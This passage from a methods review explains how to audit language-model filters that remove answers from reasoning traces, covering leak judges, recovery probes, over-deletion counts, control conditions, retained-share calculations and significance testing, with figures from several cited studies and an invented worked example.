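Cheng and colleagues then inspected 50 examples from each of the two datasets and agreed with the judge on all 100. This is good evidence that a current model can find explicit statements when the prompt defines them this tightly. They agreed with the judge less often, in 42 of 50 cases, on their vaguer distinction between general approaches and concrete progress. But 50 cases is a small sample, and a judge with a 6% error rate would get all 50 right about one time in twenty. They don't report whether the inspectors saw the judge's label before deciding, and seeing it would make agreement more likely.

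Overall agreement can mislead when leaks are rare. If 3% of texts leak, a judge that always answers "no" agrees with a careful person 97% of the time and catches nothing. A validation sample should therefore contain enough leaks to measure recall. Because the filtering procedure stores every deleted sentence, researchers can create leaks by putting one back into each of 50 filtered traces. They then mix these with 50 unaltered traces and count how many planted leaks the judge finds. The filter already caught these sentences, so they are likely to be easier to detect than the leaks it missed. It helps to add some harder ones by hand, such as a paraphrase or a passage that rules out every other option.

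Both published prompts would need changes before being used in a filter audit. Both judges look for the correct answer, so they would miss a leaked 57 in a clinic trace that ends with the wrong result. Cheng and colleagues' prompt also excludes partial narrowing, which made sense for finding where a trace states its answer but would let "It can't be A, B or D" through in an audit. A judge for filtered traces needs the question, the writer's own answer, the whole filtered trace and the filter's cut-off. It should also quote any sentence that leaks the answer, so that a person can check the verdict quickly.

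### Guessing the answer without the question

A *recovery probe* is a model that tries to guess the answer from the filtered trace without seeing the question. If it succeeds more often than it should, the text reveals the answer, even if no single sentence states it. Unlike a judge, a probe doesn't need a definition of what counts as stating the answer.

In a multiple-choice test, a probe can sometimes pick the correct answer from the options alone, for example if the correct option tends to be the longest. Researchers therefore need a control, which is a second probe that receives only the options. The difference between the two probes' success rates measures what the trace adds.

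In *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026) used this comparison as part of a longer audit. They trained a small model to write short hints that help larger commercial models answer questions about photographs. GPT-5 wrote the training hints with access to the correct answer and an explanation of it. The small model doesn't receive the answer when it is in use, but it could have learned from those examples to reveal answers in its hints.

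The researchers began auditing the training hints while collecting them. A second copy of GPT-5, acting as editor, checked each hint against four rules. A hint had to contrast two plausible alternatives without giving away the answer, sounding certain or including unnecessary reasoning. The editor asked for changes to 8.4% of first-round hints. After up to three rounds, 2.6% of all proposed hints still broke a rule, and the researchers discarded them. These percentages cover all four rules, so they aren't leakage rates. They also depend on the editor's judgment, and because the editor is the same model as the hint writer, it may miss the same problems.

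Next, the researchers read 100 randomly chosen hints from the finished system alongside the questions and options. They found none that revealed or implied the correct answer. If about 3% of the system's hints did so, a random sample of 100 would still contain none one time in twenty.

Finally, they trained three text-only probes of increasing capacity. Each started from MiniLM, which turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The first probe left MiniLM unchanged and added a linear classifier, the second added a small neural network instead, and the third trained MiniLM and the network together. The researchers tested the probes on 1,145 questions outside the training set. Every question had four options, so guessing gives 25%. The table shows the average accuracy over three training runs, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The hints differ by row because the small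 model adapts its hints to the commercial model that will receive them.

| Hints written for | Probe | Options only | Options and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Linear | 24.6% (22.0–27.1) | 22.4% (20.0–24.8) |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Small network | 25.7% (23.3–28.1) | 23.6% (20.9–26.3) |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Fully trained | 27.4% (24.6–30.2) | 28.6% (22.1–37.8) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Linear | 24.6% (22.0–27.1) | 23.7% (21.2–26.1) |
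| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Small network | 25.7% (23.3–28.1) | 23.4% (20.9–26.0) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Fully trained | 27.4% (24.6–30.2) | 23.9% (21.5–26.2) |
| GPT-5 Nano | Linear | 24.6% (22.0–27.1) | 26.1% (23.6–28.7) |
| GPT-5 Nano | Small network | 25.7% (23.3–28.1) | 23.5% (21.0–26.1) |
| GPT-5 Nano | Fully trained | 27.4% (24.6–30.2) | 30.5% (22.9–37.3) |

Adding the hint lowered accuracy in six of the nine comparisons, and none of the three increases was statistically significant. Hou and colleagues report no evidence of leakage that a probe could recover.

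The fully trained probe makes that conclusion less secure. For the Claude and GPT-5 Nano hints, its intervals reach 37% or more. They are about three times as wide as 1,145 questions alone would produce, so the three training runs must have differed a lot. An average can have an upper limit that high only if at least one run scored well above 30%. If one run learns to recover answers from the hints, the hints contain information about the answers, whatever the other two runs found. Researchers who use probes should report each run separately.

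The paper's three printed examples of successful hints give another reason for caution. Each begins by contrasting the correct option with the wrong option that the commercial model had chosen before. One question asked who three people in a fire engine were, and the hint opened with "Firefighters vs visitors". The answer was visitors, so the hint cut four options to two without stating the answer. If most hints worked this way, a probe that could match words in the hint with words in the options would score close to 50%. Either most hints don't work this way, or the weaker probes couldn't do the matching.

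Planting the answer in some hints would show whether the probe found nothing because the real hints don't leak the answer or because the probe can't detect leaks. If the probe can't recover an answer that the hints openly state, its failure on the real hints isn't evidence that they are free of leaks. Hou and colleagues don't describe such a test. It takes very little work, and any study that relies on a probe finding nothing should include one.

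A comparison in the same paper shows that a leaked answer can be wrong. The researchers told an untrained version of the small model to write hints without revealing an answer. In 72 of the 1,145 questions (6.3%), the hint clearly leaned towards one option. The model had no access to the correct answers, so these hints reflected its own guesses. A probe that checks only for the correct answer would miss many of these cases. An audit of filtered traces should test whether a probe can recover the answer the writer gave.

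Probes have a different weakness when the trace contains calculations. After a perfect filter with the middle cut-off, the clinic trace still reads "12 × 6 = 72. 8 left, so take 72 − 8." A probe can compute 64 from that without seeing the question, so the test would count what the researchers consider legitimate reasoning as a leak. For mathematical traces, a successful probe therefore gives an upper limit on leakage rather than an estimate of it. Making the probe answer immediately, without intermediate steps, lowers that limit, but the probe could still do a single subtraction. Recovery probes are more informative for factual and multiple-choice questions, where the remaining text shouldn't determine the answer so directly.

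Open-ended questions have no answer options to use as a control, so researchers can instead give the probe a filtered trace from a different question and measure how often it still gives the correct answer. This accounts for answers that are correct only because they are common, such as small whole numbers.

### Finding the reasoning that the filter deleted

An empty trace would pass all three of these checks, so they can't detect when the filter deletes too much. To find wrongly deleted text, researchers have to look at what the filter removed.

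Finding wrongly deleted sentences is less work than finding leaks. When a filter returns whole units, a program can compare the input with the output and list everything the filter deleted. A person reads only that list and marks the sentences that should have stayed. Finding leaks means reading everything the filter kept, which is usually several times longer.

Researchers can learn little from the total share of text that the filter kept, because a filter that keeps 85% of a trace could have removed the wrong 15%. The share is more useful when they calculate it for each type of sentence. A good filter should delete most conclusions and closing checks and keep nearly all deductions. If it keeps 97% of the deductions in the middle of the traces but only 70% of those in the last dozen steps, it is probably treating anything near the end as part of the answer.

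Researchers should also compare how much the filter deletes from traces that end in a correct answer with how much it deletes from traces that end in a wrong one. If it deletes more from one group, the two groups' scores are no longer comparable.

People have to supply the labels at some point. Ideally, two people label the original traces using the same cut-off as the filter prompt, without seeing the filter's output, because they may simply accept its choices if they see them first. They will disagree about some sentences, probably including "8 left, so take 72 − 8". The rate of disagreement limits how precise the audit can be. If two careful people disagree on 5% of sentences, the audit can't distinguish an over-deletion rate of 4% from one of 5%.

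Counting sentences treats them all as equally important, which they aren't. Deleting "Let me think about this again" does no harm, but deleting "12 × 6 = 72" leaves the reader unable to see where the 72 came from when the next step subtracts 8 from it. A program can find many of these gaps by listing every number and symbol in the filtered trace that appears in neither the question nor an earlier remaining sentence, then checking whether a deleted sentence introduced it. A person still has to look for gaps in ordinary prose, such as a "therefore" whose premise was deleted.

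Some gaps in the filtered text are unavoidable. A chain of thought may include an early guess at the answer and a test of it, as in "Suppose the clinic treated 64. Then 72 came in total, which fits." The filter has to delete the guess, so the next sentence no longer makes sense. An audit should count such cases separately, because a better prompt won't remove them.

Researchers can test whether over-deletion affects the result by restoring the sentences that the labellers marked as wrongly deleted and running the reader again. If accuracy barely changes, those sentences contributed little. If it rises by several points, the original score understated what the reasoning contributes. This test could help explain the gap between the masked and answer-removed traces in Wu and colleagues' study.

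The hint studies offer no error rates for deletion, because their models wrote new text and had nothing to preserve. The closest figure is Hou and colleagues' 8.4%, which shows that even a strong model broke explicit rules fairly often, at least in its editor's opinion. Researchers who run a filter can measure one kind of error directly. The share of first outputs that fail the subsequence check is how often the model changed text it should have copied or left out.

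### An example audit

In an invented example, researchers audit a filter on 100 traces with 1,000 sentences in total. Two people label 120 of the sentences as answer-bearing under the middle cut-off. The filter deleted 150 sentences, including 108 of those 120.

| | Deleted | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-bearing | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Other | 42 | 838 | 880 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

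The filter missed 12 of the 120 answer-bearing sentences, a leakage rate of 10%. It wrongly deleted 42 of the other 880, an over-deletion rate of 4.8%. The over-deletion rate looks low partly because there are so many other sentences. Of the filter's 150 deletions, 42 were mistakes, which is 28%.

A reader needs only one leaked sentence to copy the answer, so the share of traces that leak matters more than the share of sentences that do. The 12 missed sentences would make 12% of the traces leak if each were in a different trace, but only 3% if they were all in three traces. The 42 wrongly deleted sentences could affect anywhere from a handful of traces to 42. Two filters with the same sentence-level error rates can therefore affect a reader's score very differently.

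Longer traces are more likely to leak the answer. If the filter misses each answer-bearing sentence with 10% probability, independently of the others, a trace with one such sentence leaks 10% of the time and a trace with ten leaks 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). In practice, misses tend to cluster, so slightly fewer traces leak. Labiad and colleagues' audit flagged 0.44% of hints. If those hints had been spread at random among sets of ten, about 4% of problems would have been affected, but the actual figure was 3%.

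The audit is also less precise than it seems. With 120 answer-bearing sentences, a measured leakage rate of 10% is compatible with a true rate between about 6% and 17%. Clustering of missed sentences within traces widens this range, because ten from one trace provide less evidence about the overall rate than ten from separate traces. Labeling more traces therefore improves the estimate more than labeling longer ones.

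### Making the filter stricter

A researcher who sees 10% leakage might tell the filter to delete borderline sentences too. This catches more answers but also removes more reasoning. The table continues the invented example with the same traces and labels.

| Instruction when in doubt | Sentences deleted | Answer-bearing among them | Leakage | Over-deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 100 | 90 | 30/120 = 25% | 10/880 = 1.1% |
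| None (original prompt) | 150 | 108 | 12/120 = 10% | 42/880 = 4.8% |
| Delete | 240 | 117 | 3/120 = 2.5% | 123/880 = 14.0% |

Each stricter prompt deletes more reasoning for every additional leak it catches. Going from "keep" to the original prompt catches 18 more leaks and loses 32 sentences of reasoning, or fewer than two per leak. Going from the original prompt to "delete" catches 9 more and loses 81, or nine per leak. The easy leaks are caught first, and the rest are in sentences like "take 72 − 8", where the filter can hardly separate the reasoning from the answer.

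Jangra and Muresan compared hints from 18 models and report a similar trade-off between how much information hints contain and how much they leak. Their automatic measures of both matched participants' judgements poorly, so the size of the trade-off is uncertain.

The better setting depends on what the researchers want to claim. The strict filter is safer for showing that reasoning helps without the answer, because a gain that remains despite 14% over-deletion, with only 2.5% leakage, is convincing. If the claim is that the reasoning adds nothing, the lenient filter is a fairer test, since over-deletion could produce that result by itself. Each choice makes the filter's most common error work against the conclusion. Researchers who don't know in advance what they will find can run both filters and report both scores.

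A stricter filter misses fewer answers but wrongly deletes more text. To reduce both errors, researchers have to make the filter's task easier, for instance by giving it smaller units of text to judge or adding more borderline examples to its prompt. They should tune the prompt on one set of traces and audit it on another. Otherwise, they will measure the error rates only on traces the prompt was tuned to handle.

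### What an audit should report

Pal and colleagues report no audit of their filter. The agreement they found between readers may well be real, but we can't judge from the paper how much leakage contributed to it.

A useful audit report doesn't need to be long. It should include:

- the cut-off, with the instructions that the labellers used and how often they disagreed;
- how many traces and sentences they labelled, and how they chose them;
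- the four counts of deleted and kept sentences, from which anyone can calculate either error rate;
- the number of traces with at least one leak, separately for correct and wrong writer answers;
- the leaks by kind of answer content, because a missed elimination and a missed "The answer is 64" have different causes;
- the full prompt of any judge, with its precision and recall against human labels;
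- the results of each probe run, the control, and a test with planted leaks;
- the original and filtered traces, with the deleted sentences marked.

The last item is the most valuable because other researchers can use it to apply a different cut-off to the same traces without rerunning the experiment.

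## Choosing the comparison conditions and computing the result

The basic test compares how accurately a reader answers when given no trace, the filtered trace and the full trace. Four further conditions help rule out other explanations for a difference between these scores. The table below gives invented scores for a set of 100 questions like the clinic one.

| Condition | Text the reader gets for the clinic question | Score over 100 questions |
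|---|---|---|
| No trace | None | 40% |
| Unrelated trace | A filtered trace of the same length from another question | 38% |
| Filtered trace | Steps 1 and 2 | 60% |
| Answer alone | "The answer is 64." | 86% |
| Answer restored | Steps 1 and 2, then "The answer is 64." | 88% |
| Control deletion | Steps 3 to 5 | 89% |
| Full trace | Steps 1 to 5 | 90% |

The filtered traces raise the score by 20 points over no trace. Unrelated traces of the same length don't raise it, so the gain comes from what the filtered traces contain about the question.

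Going from the filtered to the full trace adds another 30 points, but that gain reflects everything the filter removed, including closing checks and any reasoning it deleted by mistake. Adding one plain statement of the answer back to the filtered trace recovers 28 of those points, and the other deleted text accounts for the remaining 2. Researchers should restore the answer that the writer gave, even when it is wrong.

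A high score with the answer restored doesn't prove that the filter left the reasoning intact, because a reader that copies the answer would score just as well if the filter had deleted every useful step. In this example, the reader scores 86% with the answer alone, so it is probably copying most of the time.

Control deletion removes as much non-answer text as the filter removed answer content, to check whether losing text alone does harm. The clinic trace has only two steps without answer content, so the match is inexact. This control has the same weakness, because the reader can still copy the answer. A more informative version starts from the filtered trace and deletes the same amount of reasoning again. If the score drops from 60% to 58%, modest over-deletion probably didn't matter, but if it drops to 45%, over-deletion could explain much of the loss. The extra cuts should come from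 the same part of the trace as the filter's cuts, which is usually the end.

### The last line and the rest of the trace

In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, Li, Shi and Li (2026) ran several of these conditions on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require combining facts from different passages. Qwen3 models with 4 and 14 billion parameters wrote a trace for each question and then answered from it, with the passages still in their context. The table shows how often the answer exactly matched the reference across 2,000 questions from each set.

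| Text supplied as the trace | HotpotQA, 4B | HotpotQA, 14B | MuSiQue, 4B | MuSiQue, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own trace | 48.0% | 53.1% | 29.9% | 35.9% |
| Last line only | 46.0% | 52.2% | 30.0% | 34.7% |
| Trace without its last line | 42.1% | 50.2% | 21.4% | 32.2% |
| Summary of the relevant facts | 47.5% | 51.6% | 32.6% | 38.1% |
| Trace from another question | 7.2% | 8.7% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
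| Note that the reasoning is masked | 41.8% | 43.7% | 18.2% | 25.6% |
| Nothing | 37.9% | 43.3% | 16.1% | 24.5% |

Keeping only the last line gave scores within 2 points of the whole trace in every case, while removing it lowered scores by 2.9 to 8.5 points. But cutting the last line is a crude way to remove the answer. It could leave the answer elsewhere in the trace or delete reasoning along with it, and either could have affected the scores without the last line.

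The summary consisted of sentences from the passages, cut to the length of the model's own trace. It did about as well as the trace on HotpotQA and slightly better on MuSiQue, so for these questions the trace may help mainly by picking out the right facts. The comparison favors the summary, because Li and colleagues used the datasets' annotations to choose the sentences, while the model had to find them itself.

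Giving the reader a trace from another question greatly worsened its performance, even though it still had the passages it needed. These traces didn't contain the correct answer, but they presumably stated the other question's answer, which the reader may have copied. In a separate test, Li and colleagues replaced the correct answer in a trace with the title of an irrelevant passage. Four Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, gave that title as their answer in 27.5% to 41.8% of cases.

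An unrelated trace should also go through the filter that removes answers. Otherwise, it tests the effect of a misleading answer as well as length. An unfiltered trace would also be a poor baseline. On HotpotQA, the 4B model's own trace appears to add 41 points compared with the trace from another question, but it adds only 6 compared with the masking note.

In the replacement test, inserting the wrong title made 39.9% to 63.6% of previously correct answers wrong. As one control, Li and colleagues deleted the step most similar to a relevant passage, which made only 5.4% to 16.3% wrong. As a second control, they had a small model paraphrase the traces and subtracted the share of answers that paraphrasing alone made wrong. This left 38% to 63% for the wrong title and 4% to 12% for the deleted step. A paraphrase control is useful whenever a filter is allowed to rewrite text.

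### Length, style and vocabulary

A trace might help just by giving the model more text to process, or by prompting a style associated with careful answers. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, tested these possibilities with five open models on MMLU-Pro and on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. They put each model's own trace back into its context and made it answer with a single letter. Then they replaced the trace with one of three texts with the same number of tokens.

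Random tokens matched the original trace only in length. The opening of another question's trace also matched its style of reasoning. The original tokens in random order kept its vocabulary. The table gives the changes in accuracy on MMLU-Pro, in percentage points, relative to giving the model no trace.

| Model | No trace | Own trace | Random tokens | Another question's trace | Shuffled tokens |
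|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 40.4% | +29.2 | −0.3 | −6.2 | +6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.1% | +18.1 | +0.7 | −7.2 | +4.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50.4% | +26.2 | −0.8 | −14.1 | +6.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.5% | +32.1 | −1.0 | −18.4 | +10.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 46.4% | +33.1 | −1.6 | −13.3 | +10.8 |

Length made almost no difference, and the style of reasoning without the right content hurt performance. Results on GPQA Diamond were similar but noisier. Gekhman and colleagues, however, found that repeated filler raised accuracy on factual questions by 5 to 9 points. Their filler was a sensible phrase rather than random tokens, and their task was recall, so a length control is worth running on each new task.

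Shuffling the tokens preserved between a quarter and a third of the gain on MMLU-Pro, a smaller share than Wang and Wei preserved by shuffling whole words. This may be because many tokens are pieces of words, so shuffling them breaks up the words too.

Ballon and colleagues' experiment rules out length and style as the main explanation for the gains, and they conclude that the gains come from content specific to the question. But the answer is also specific to the question, and none of their controls removes it. Researchers still need to test a trace with the answer removed to find out how much of the gain comes from the reasoning.

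### A second deletion for comparison

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Tool Traces in Agentic LLMs*, paired a targeted deletion with a control deletion, though on a different kind of trace. They trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether an immune-cell receptor binds to a particular peptide (a short protein fragment). The model received the output of five analysis tools as evidence. Its AUROC on 4,898 test cases was 0.81. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random binding pair above a random non-binding pair, so guessing gives 0.5.

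A simple text classifier pointed to a shortcut in one tool's output, which included a file name with a database number whose first digits happened to correlate with the correct label. When the researchers replaced every such number with a placeholder, the AUROC fell to 0.50, but it stayed at 0.82 when they instead replaced every mention of the peptide. The peptide edit made more replacements (63,674, versus 50,778 for the database edit), so the amount of editing can't explain the difference.

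The researchers also made about 3.6 million replacements of headings, tags and field names, which lowered the AUROC to 0.52. They call this "a sensitivity analysis rather than a clean control", since it removed many overlapping cues at once. Without the peptide edit, a sceptic could have attributed the original drop to this kind of general damage.

Even the well-matched pair has limits because, as Liu and colleagues point out, an edit can remove other signals along with the target or make the input look unlike anything the model saw in training. A comparable control for a filter that masks answers would use the same placeholder to mask a similar number of values that aren't the answer.

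### Answering at once or reasoning further

In *force-answer mode*, the reader must answer immediately from the trace. Cheng and colleagues close the trace as if the reasoning were finished and add a cue such as "Based on the reasoning so far, the final answer is". In *free-generation mode*, the reader may continue reasoning before it answers, so they leave the trace open and add the same cue after the reader's continuation.

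Force-answer mode measures what the text supplies more or less directly. After steps 1 and 2 of the clinic trace, the reader only has to subtract 8 from 72, which many models can do without writing anything down. If the filtered trace stops five calculations short of the answer, the reader will probably fail, even if the trace explains the method well. Free-generation mode can measure the value of such an explanation because the reader can write out the remaining calculations. It also lets the reader recover from a mistake in the trace. Ballon and colleagues found that free generation raised recovery from misleading partial traces by 16 to 43 percentage points.

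The no-trace baseline has to use the same mode as the other conditions. On GPQA Diamond, gpt-oss-120b scored 42% when it had to answer at once (force-answer mode) and 73% after writing its own trace (free-generation mode). Suppose another model's full trace brings it to 80% in either mode. The trace adds 38 points in force-answer mode but only about 7 in free-generation mode, where the model can write its own trace if it isn't given one. If researchers compared a free-generation score with a force-answer baseline, they would attribute gains from the model's own reasoning to the trace it was given.

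The modes can also get mixed up by accident. Gemma4-E4B sometimes wrote an empty trace, and when Li and colleagues gave that trace back to it, it reasoned again before answering. This would have turned the own-trace condition into free-generation mode, so they excluded those questions from the comparison. In the no-trace condition, where a masking note replaced the trace, 15% of the model's MuSiQue answers ran past 120 characters, and all of these counted as wrong. Part of the measured benefit of a trace was therefore that it made the model answer in the right format.

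The position of the trace also matters. Li and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b traces based on edited passages and then showed it the original passages, or the reverse, so that the trace and the evidence supported different answers. On HotpotQA, the model followed the evidence in 24% of these conflicts when the trace was in its own reasoning section, and in 78% when the trace came in a new message before the evidence. When the trace and the evidence agreed, the trace raised accuracy by 4.7 points in both set-ups. A trace can therefore improve accuracy equally in two positions even though the model defers to it much more in one of them, so a study should report where it placed the trace.

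### How the reader's ability changes the result

A weak reader can copy an answer it could not have worked out itself. Cheng and colleagues' readers solved between 16% and 46% of the AIME problems on their own. When they were given complete traces from stronger models, their accuracy was on average within 0.2 points of the writer's. The full-trace condition therefore hides most of the difference between readers.

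Once the answer is removed from the trace, the result depends on the reader's ability. A reader that can't do algebra gets little from a correct equation, while a strong one may need only the first line. The result therefore describes the trace and the reader together. Testing several readers of different strengths shows how much it depends on the choice of reader.

### Accuracy gain and retained share

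The *accuracy gain* of a condition is its accuracy minus the accuracy with no trace. It is a net figure, because a trace can also turn right answers into wrong ones. Ballon and colleagues found that models given their own full traces went from right to wrong on 7% to 11% of the GPQA Diamond questions.

The *retained share* compares two gains:

```
retained share = (A_filtered − A_none) / (A_full − A_none)
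```

With the invented scores, the filtered traces keep (60 − 40) / (90 − 40), or 40%, of the benefit of the full traces.

This doesn't mean that the reasoning produced 40% of the gain and the answer the other 60%. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the 14B model on HotpotQA retained 90% of the gain over the masking-note baseline with only the last line, and 69% with everything except the last line. These shares total 159% because either part can often produce the gain without the other.

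The choice of baseline can greatly change the share of the gain that a trace retains. For the 4B model on HotpotQA, the trace without its last line retains 5% of the gain if the baseline is the masking note and 42% if it is an empty trace. The two baselines differ by 3.9 points, which is large relative to the full gain of 6 to 10 points.

A small full gain makes the share unstable. If a trace raises accuracy from 55% to 60%, a change of one point in the filtered score moves the share by 20 percentage points. A negative full gain makes the share meaningless. Pal and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B scored 45% on a set of medical calculations with an empty trace and 43% with its own trace after their filter had removed the answer. If a full trace lowered accuracy from 45% to 43% and its filtered version scored 44%, the formula would give a share of 50%, even though both texts reduced the reader's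 accuracy.

A weak writer is more likely to make mistakes that lower a strong reader's score below its baseline. When GPT-OSS-20B was given traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, its score on the same calculations fell to 24%. Removing a wrong answer from such a trace may improve the score, so researchers should report results separately for questions the writer got right and wrong.

A similar problem arises when the reader already scores near its ceiling without a trace. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss-20b answered 92.0% of questions correctly without a trace and 96.7% with one. When they added irrelevant passages, the score without a trace fell to 81.8% but the score with one stayed at 96.5%, so the measured gain from the same traces rose from 4.7 to 14.7 points. Harder questions leave more room to measure a gain, but keeping only those the reader failed in the baseline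 run overstates it, because some of those failures were chance and the reader would get them right on a second attempt without any trace. Researchers can avoid this by selecting the questions with one set of runs and measuring the baseline with another.

The share can also exceed 100%. Ballon and colleagues noticed that Qwen3-8B put its answer in a LaTeX box in 27% of its traces, and that the model then tended to choose option A whatever the question was. On MMLU-Pro, it scored 34% with the boxed traces and 72% with the others. Deleting the boxes might therefore raise the score above that of the full traces. It is safest to report all the accuracies next to the share, and to leave out the share when the full gain isn't clearly above zero.

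### Agreement between readers

Pal and colleagues also measure *agreement*, which is how often different readers give the same answer when they receive the same trace, because accuracy doesn't reveal whether readers draw the same wrong conclusion. The simplest version is the share of reader pairs whose answers match. Five readers form ten pairs. If three of them answer 64 and two answer 57, three pairs match in the first group and one in the second, so agreement is 40%. The final figure is the average over the questions.

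Agreement between readers also needs a no-trace baseline. Readers may agree because a question is easy, because they learned from similar data, or by chance when there are only a few options. In Pal and colleagues' medical set, pairs of readers agreed 25% of the time with empty traces.

Comparing each reader's answer with the writer's own answer tests whether the readers reached the writer's conclusion. High agreement among the readers doesn't show this, since they could all have misread the trace in the same way. It also doesn't show that their answer is correct.

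### Correcting for leaks that remain

An audit of a sample estimates *l*, the share of filtered traces that still reveal the answer. The measured accuracy is then a mixture of two groups:

```
A_filtered = (1 − l) × A_clean + l × A_leaked
A_clean    = (A_filtered − l × A_leaked) / (1 − l)
```

Suppose the audit finds leaks in 12% of traces, and the reader answers 95% of those correctly. If the measured accuracy is 0.60, A_clean is (0.60 − 0.12 × 0.95) / 0.88, or about 0.55. In the invented example, this lowers the retained share from 40% to about 30%, so leaks in 12% of traces can account for about a quarter of the apparent benefit.

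The first equation is true by definition. Treating A_clean as the accuracy that all the traces would have had without leaks, however, assumes that the leaking and clean traces are equally hard. This may well be false, because longer traces have more chances to leak, and Ballon and colleagues found that models were less accurate on questions with longer traces. If the reader would have scored only 35% on the leaking traces after proper filtering, the accuracy over all traces would have been about 53% rather than 55%.

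The leak rate and A_leaked are also both uncertain. If the 12% comes from 100 audited traces, the true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 20%, so A_clean could be from 0.57 (at 7%) to 0.51 (at 20%). Twelve leaking traces are too few to measure A_leaked well, but the score with the answer restored is a rough substitute that uses every question. The correction should be calculated separately for traces where the writer's answer was correct and traces where it was wrong, because a leaked wrong answer lowers the reader's score. If an audit has covered every trace, researchers can instead repair the leaking ones and run the reader again.

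### How precise the result is

The *standard error* is the typical distance between a measured accuracy and the accuracy over an unlimited supply of similar questions. For accuracy *p* on *n* independent questions, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). Pal and colleagues drew 100 questions from each dataset. At that sample size, an accuracy of 40% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors on either side, so the true accuracy could be from 30% to 50%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many questions.

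A comparison between two conditions can be more precise than this suggests, because the reader answers the same questions in both. In the invented example, suppose the reader gets 24 questions right only with the filtered trace and 4 right only without a trace. The other 72 have the same result in both conditions, so they don't show which condition is better. The standard error of the 20-point difference is 0.05 with this pairing, compared with 0.07 if each condition had used different questions.

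McNemar's test uses only the questions that changed. Its statistic here is (24 − 4)² / (24 + 4), or 14.3. A value this large would occur less than one time in a thousand if the two conditions were equally good. Ballon and colleagues use this test for their controls, and switch to an exact calculation when fewer than 25 questions change.

The retained share is a ratio of two differences that both depend on the no-trace score, so it has no such simple formula. Researchers can use the *bootstrap* instead:

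1. Draw 100 questions at random from the original 100, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each question drawn, take its results in every condition together.
3. Calculate the retained share for this new set.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the values.

Li and colleagues use 2,000 repetitions. For the invented scores, the interval for the retained share is about 24% to 56%, assuming that with the full trace the model still correctly answers every question it gets right in either of the other two conditions. A study with 100 questions could therefore report a share of 40% when the true figure is 25% or 50%.

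Resampling has to draw whole questions, because several answers to one question are not independent. Ballon and colleagues ran each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions three times and tested the results as 594 separate pairs. This makes the evidence look stronger than it is, though their main effects are large enough to pass a stricter test. Li and colleagues keep both answers from each pair of conflicting passages together when they resample. Ten pairs of readers on one question should also stay together. It is safer to draw whole families if the questions come in families, as in one of Pal and colleagues' sets, which has five examples for each of 20 tasks.

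## What experiments with filtered traces have found

Few studies have used a language model to remove the answer from a trace and then measured how the remaining text affects a reader. The two with the fullest results seem to disagree. Pal and colleagues found that traces from good writers kept most of their value without the answer, while Wu and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply and concluded that models depend on the stated answer. The results differ less when both are calculated the same way, but they still differ.

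### Five models reading each other's traces

Pal and colleagues tested five open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used 100 questions from MedCalc-Bench, where the model reads a patient note and calculates a clinical value, and 100 examples from Instruction Induction, where it is given five input-output pairs and writes the instruction that connects them. Each model answered with an empty trace, its own trace, another model's trace and an ensemble trace. To build an ensemble trace, several models proposed continuations of at most 15 tokens, another model picked the one it assigned the highest likelihood, and the process repeated until the trace was finished. The main results use filtered traces.

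On MedCalc-Bench, agreement between readers rose from 25% with empty traces to 66% with shared ones. For comparison, a single model's answers with and without random sampling, each based on a fresh trace, matched on only about 20% to 50% of the questions. On Instruction Induction, agreement between readers rose from 54% to 62%.

Much of the agreement on MedCalc-Bench must have been on wrong answers. Two readers can't both be right more often than their average accuracy, and no kind of filtered trace brought average accuracy above 40%, so at least 26 of the 66 percentage points of agreement were shared mistakes. Readers rarely arrive at the same wrong number by chance, so something in the trace led them there, perhaps a faulty step that they all followed or a wrong answer that the filter left in.

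Agreement tends to be higher when the answer is still in the trace. In *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer* (Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar, 2026), seven readers received unedited traces from four writers instructed to end with "The final answer is" and a value. The readers gave the writer's answer on 97% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, and on 81% of a set of commonsense questions. These figures measure agreement with the writer rather than among readers, and the questions are easier, so the difference from 66% doesn't show how much the readers copied.

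### How much accuracy the filtered traces kept

An appendix to Pal and colleagues' paper gives each reader's accuracy with full and filtered traces. Some of the printed averages don't match the individual scores (one ensemble's is given as 39%, but its five scores average 42%), so the table below uses averages recalculated from those scores. With no trace, the five readers averaged 29.4% on MedCalc-Bench.

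| Writer of the trace | Full trace | Filtered trace | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 40.6% | 39.4% | 89% |
| QwQ-32B | 40.6% | 37.0% | 68% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 40.8% | 38.2% | 77% |
| Ensemble of QwQ and DAPO, chosen by GPT-OSS | 39.4% | 39.6% | 102% |
| Ensemble of QwQ and GPT-OSS, chosen by DAPO | 42.2% | 39.0% | 75% |
| Ensemble of QwQ and OpenThinker, chosen by GPT-OSS | 38.4% | 39.0% | 107% |
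| OpenThinker-7B | 25.4% | 24.4% | None (no gain) |
| Nemotron-1.5B | 19.6% | 23.4% | None (no gain) |

After filtering, traces from the three largest models kept between two-thirds and nine-tenths of their benefit. Each average includes the result for the model reading its own trace, but excluding that result changes the averages little (90%, 71% and 76%).

Individual readers differ much more than one would expect from the averages. Each pair of figures in the next table gives accuracy with the full trace, then with the filtered trace.

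| Reader | No trace | GPT-OSS traces | QwQ traces | DAPO traces | Nemotron traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
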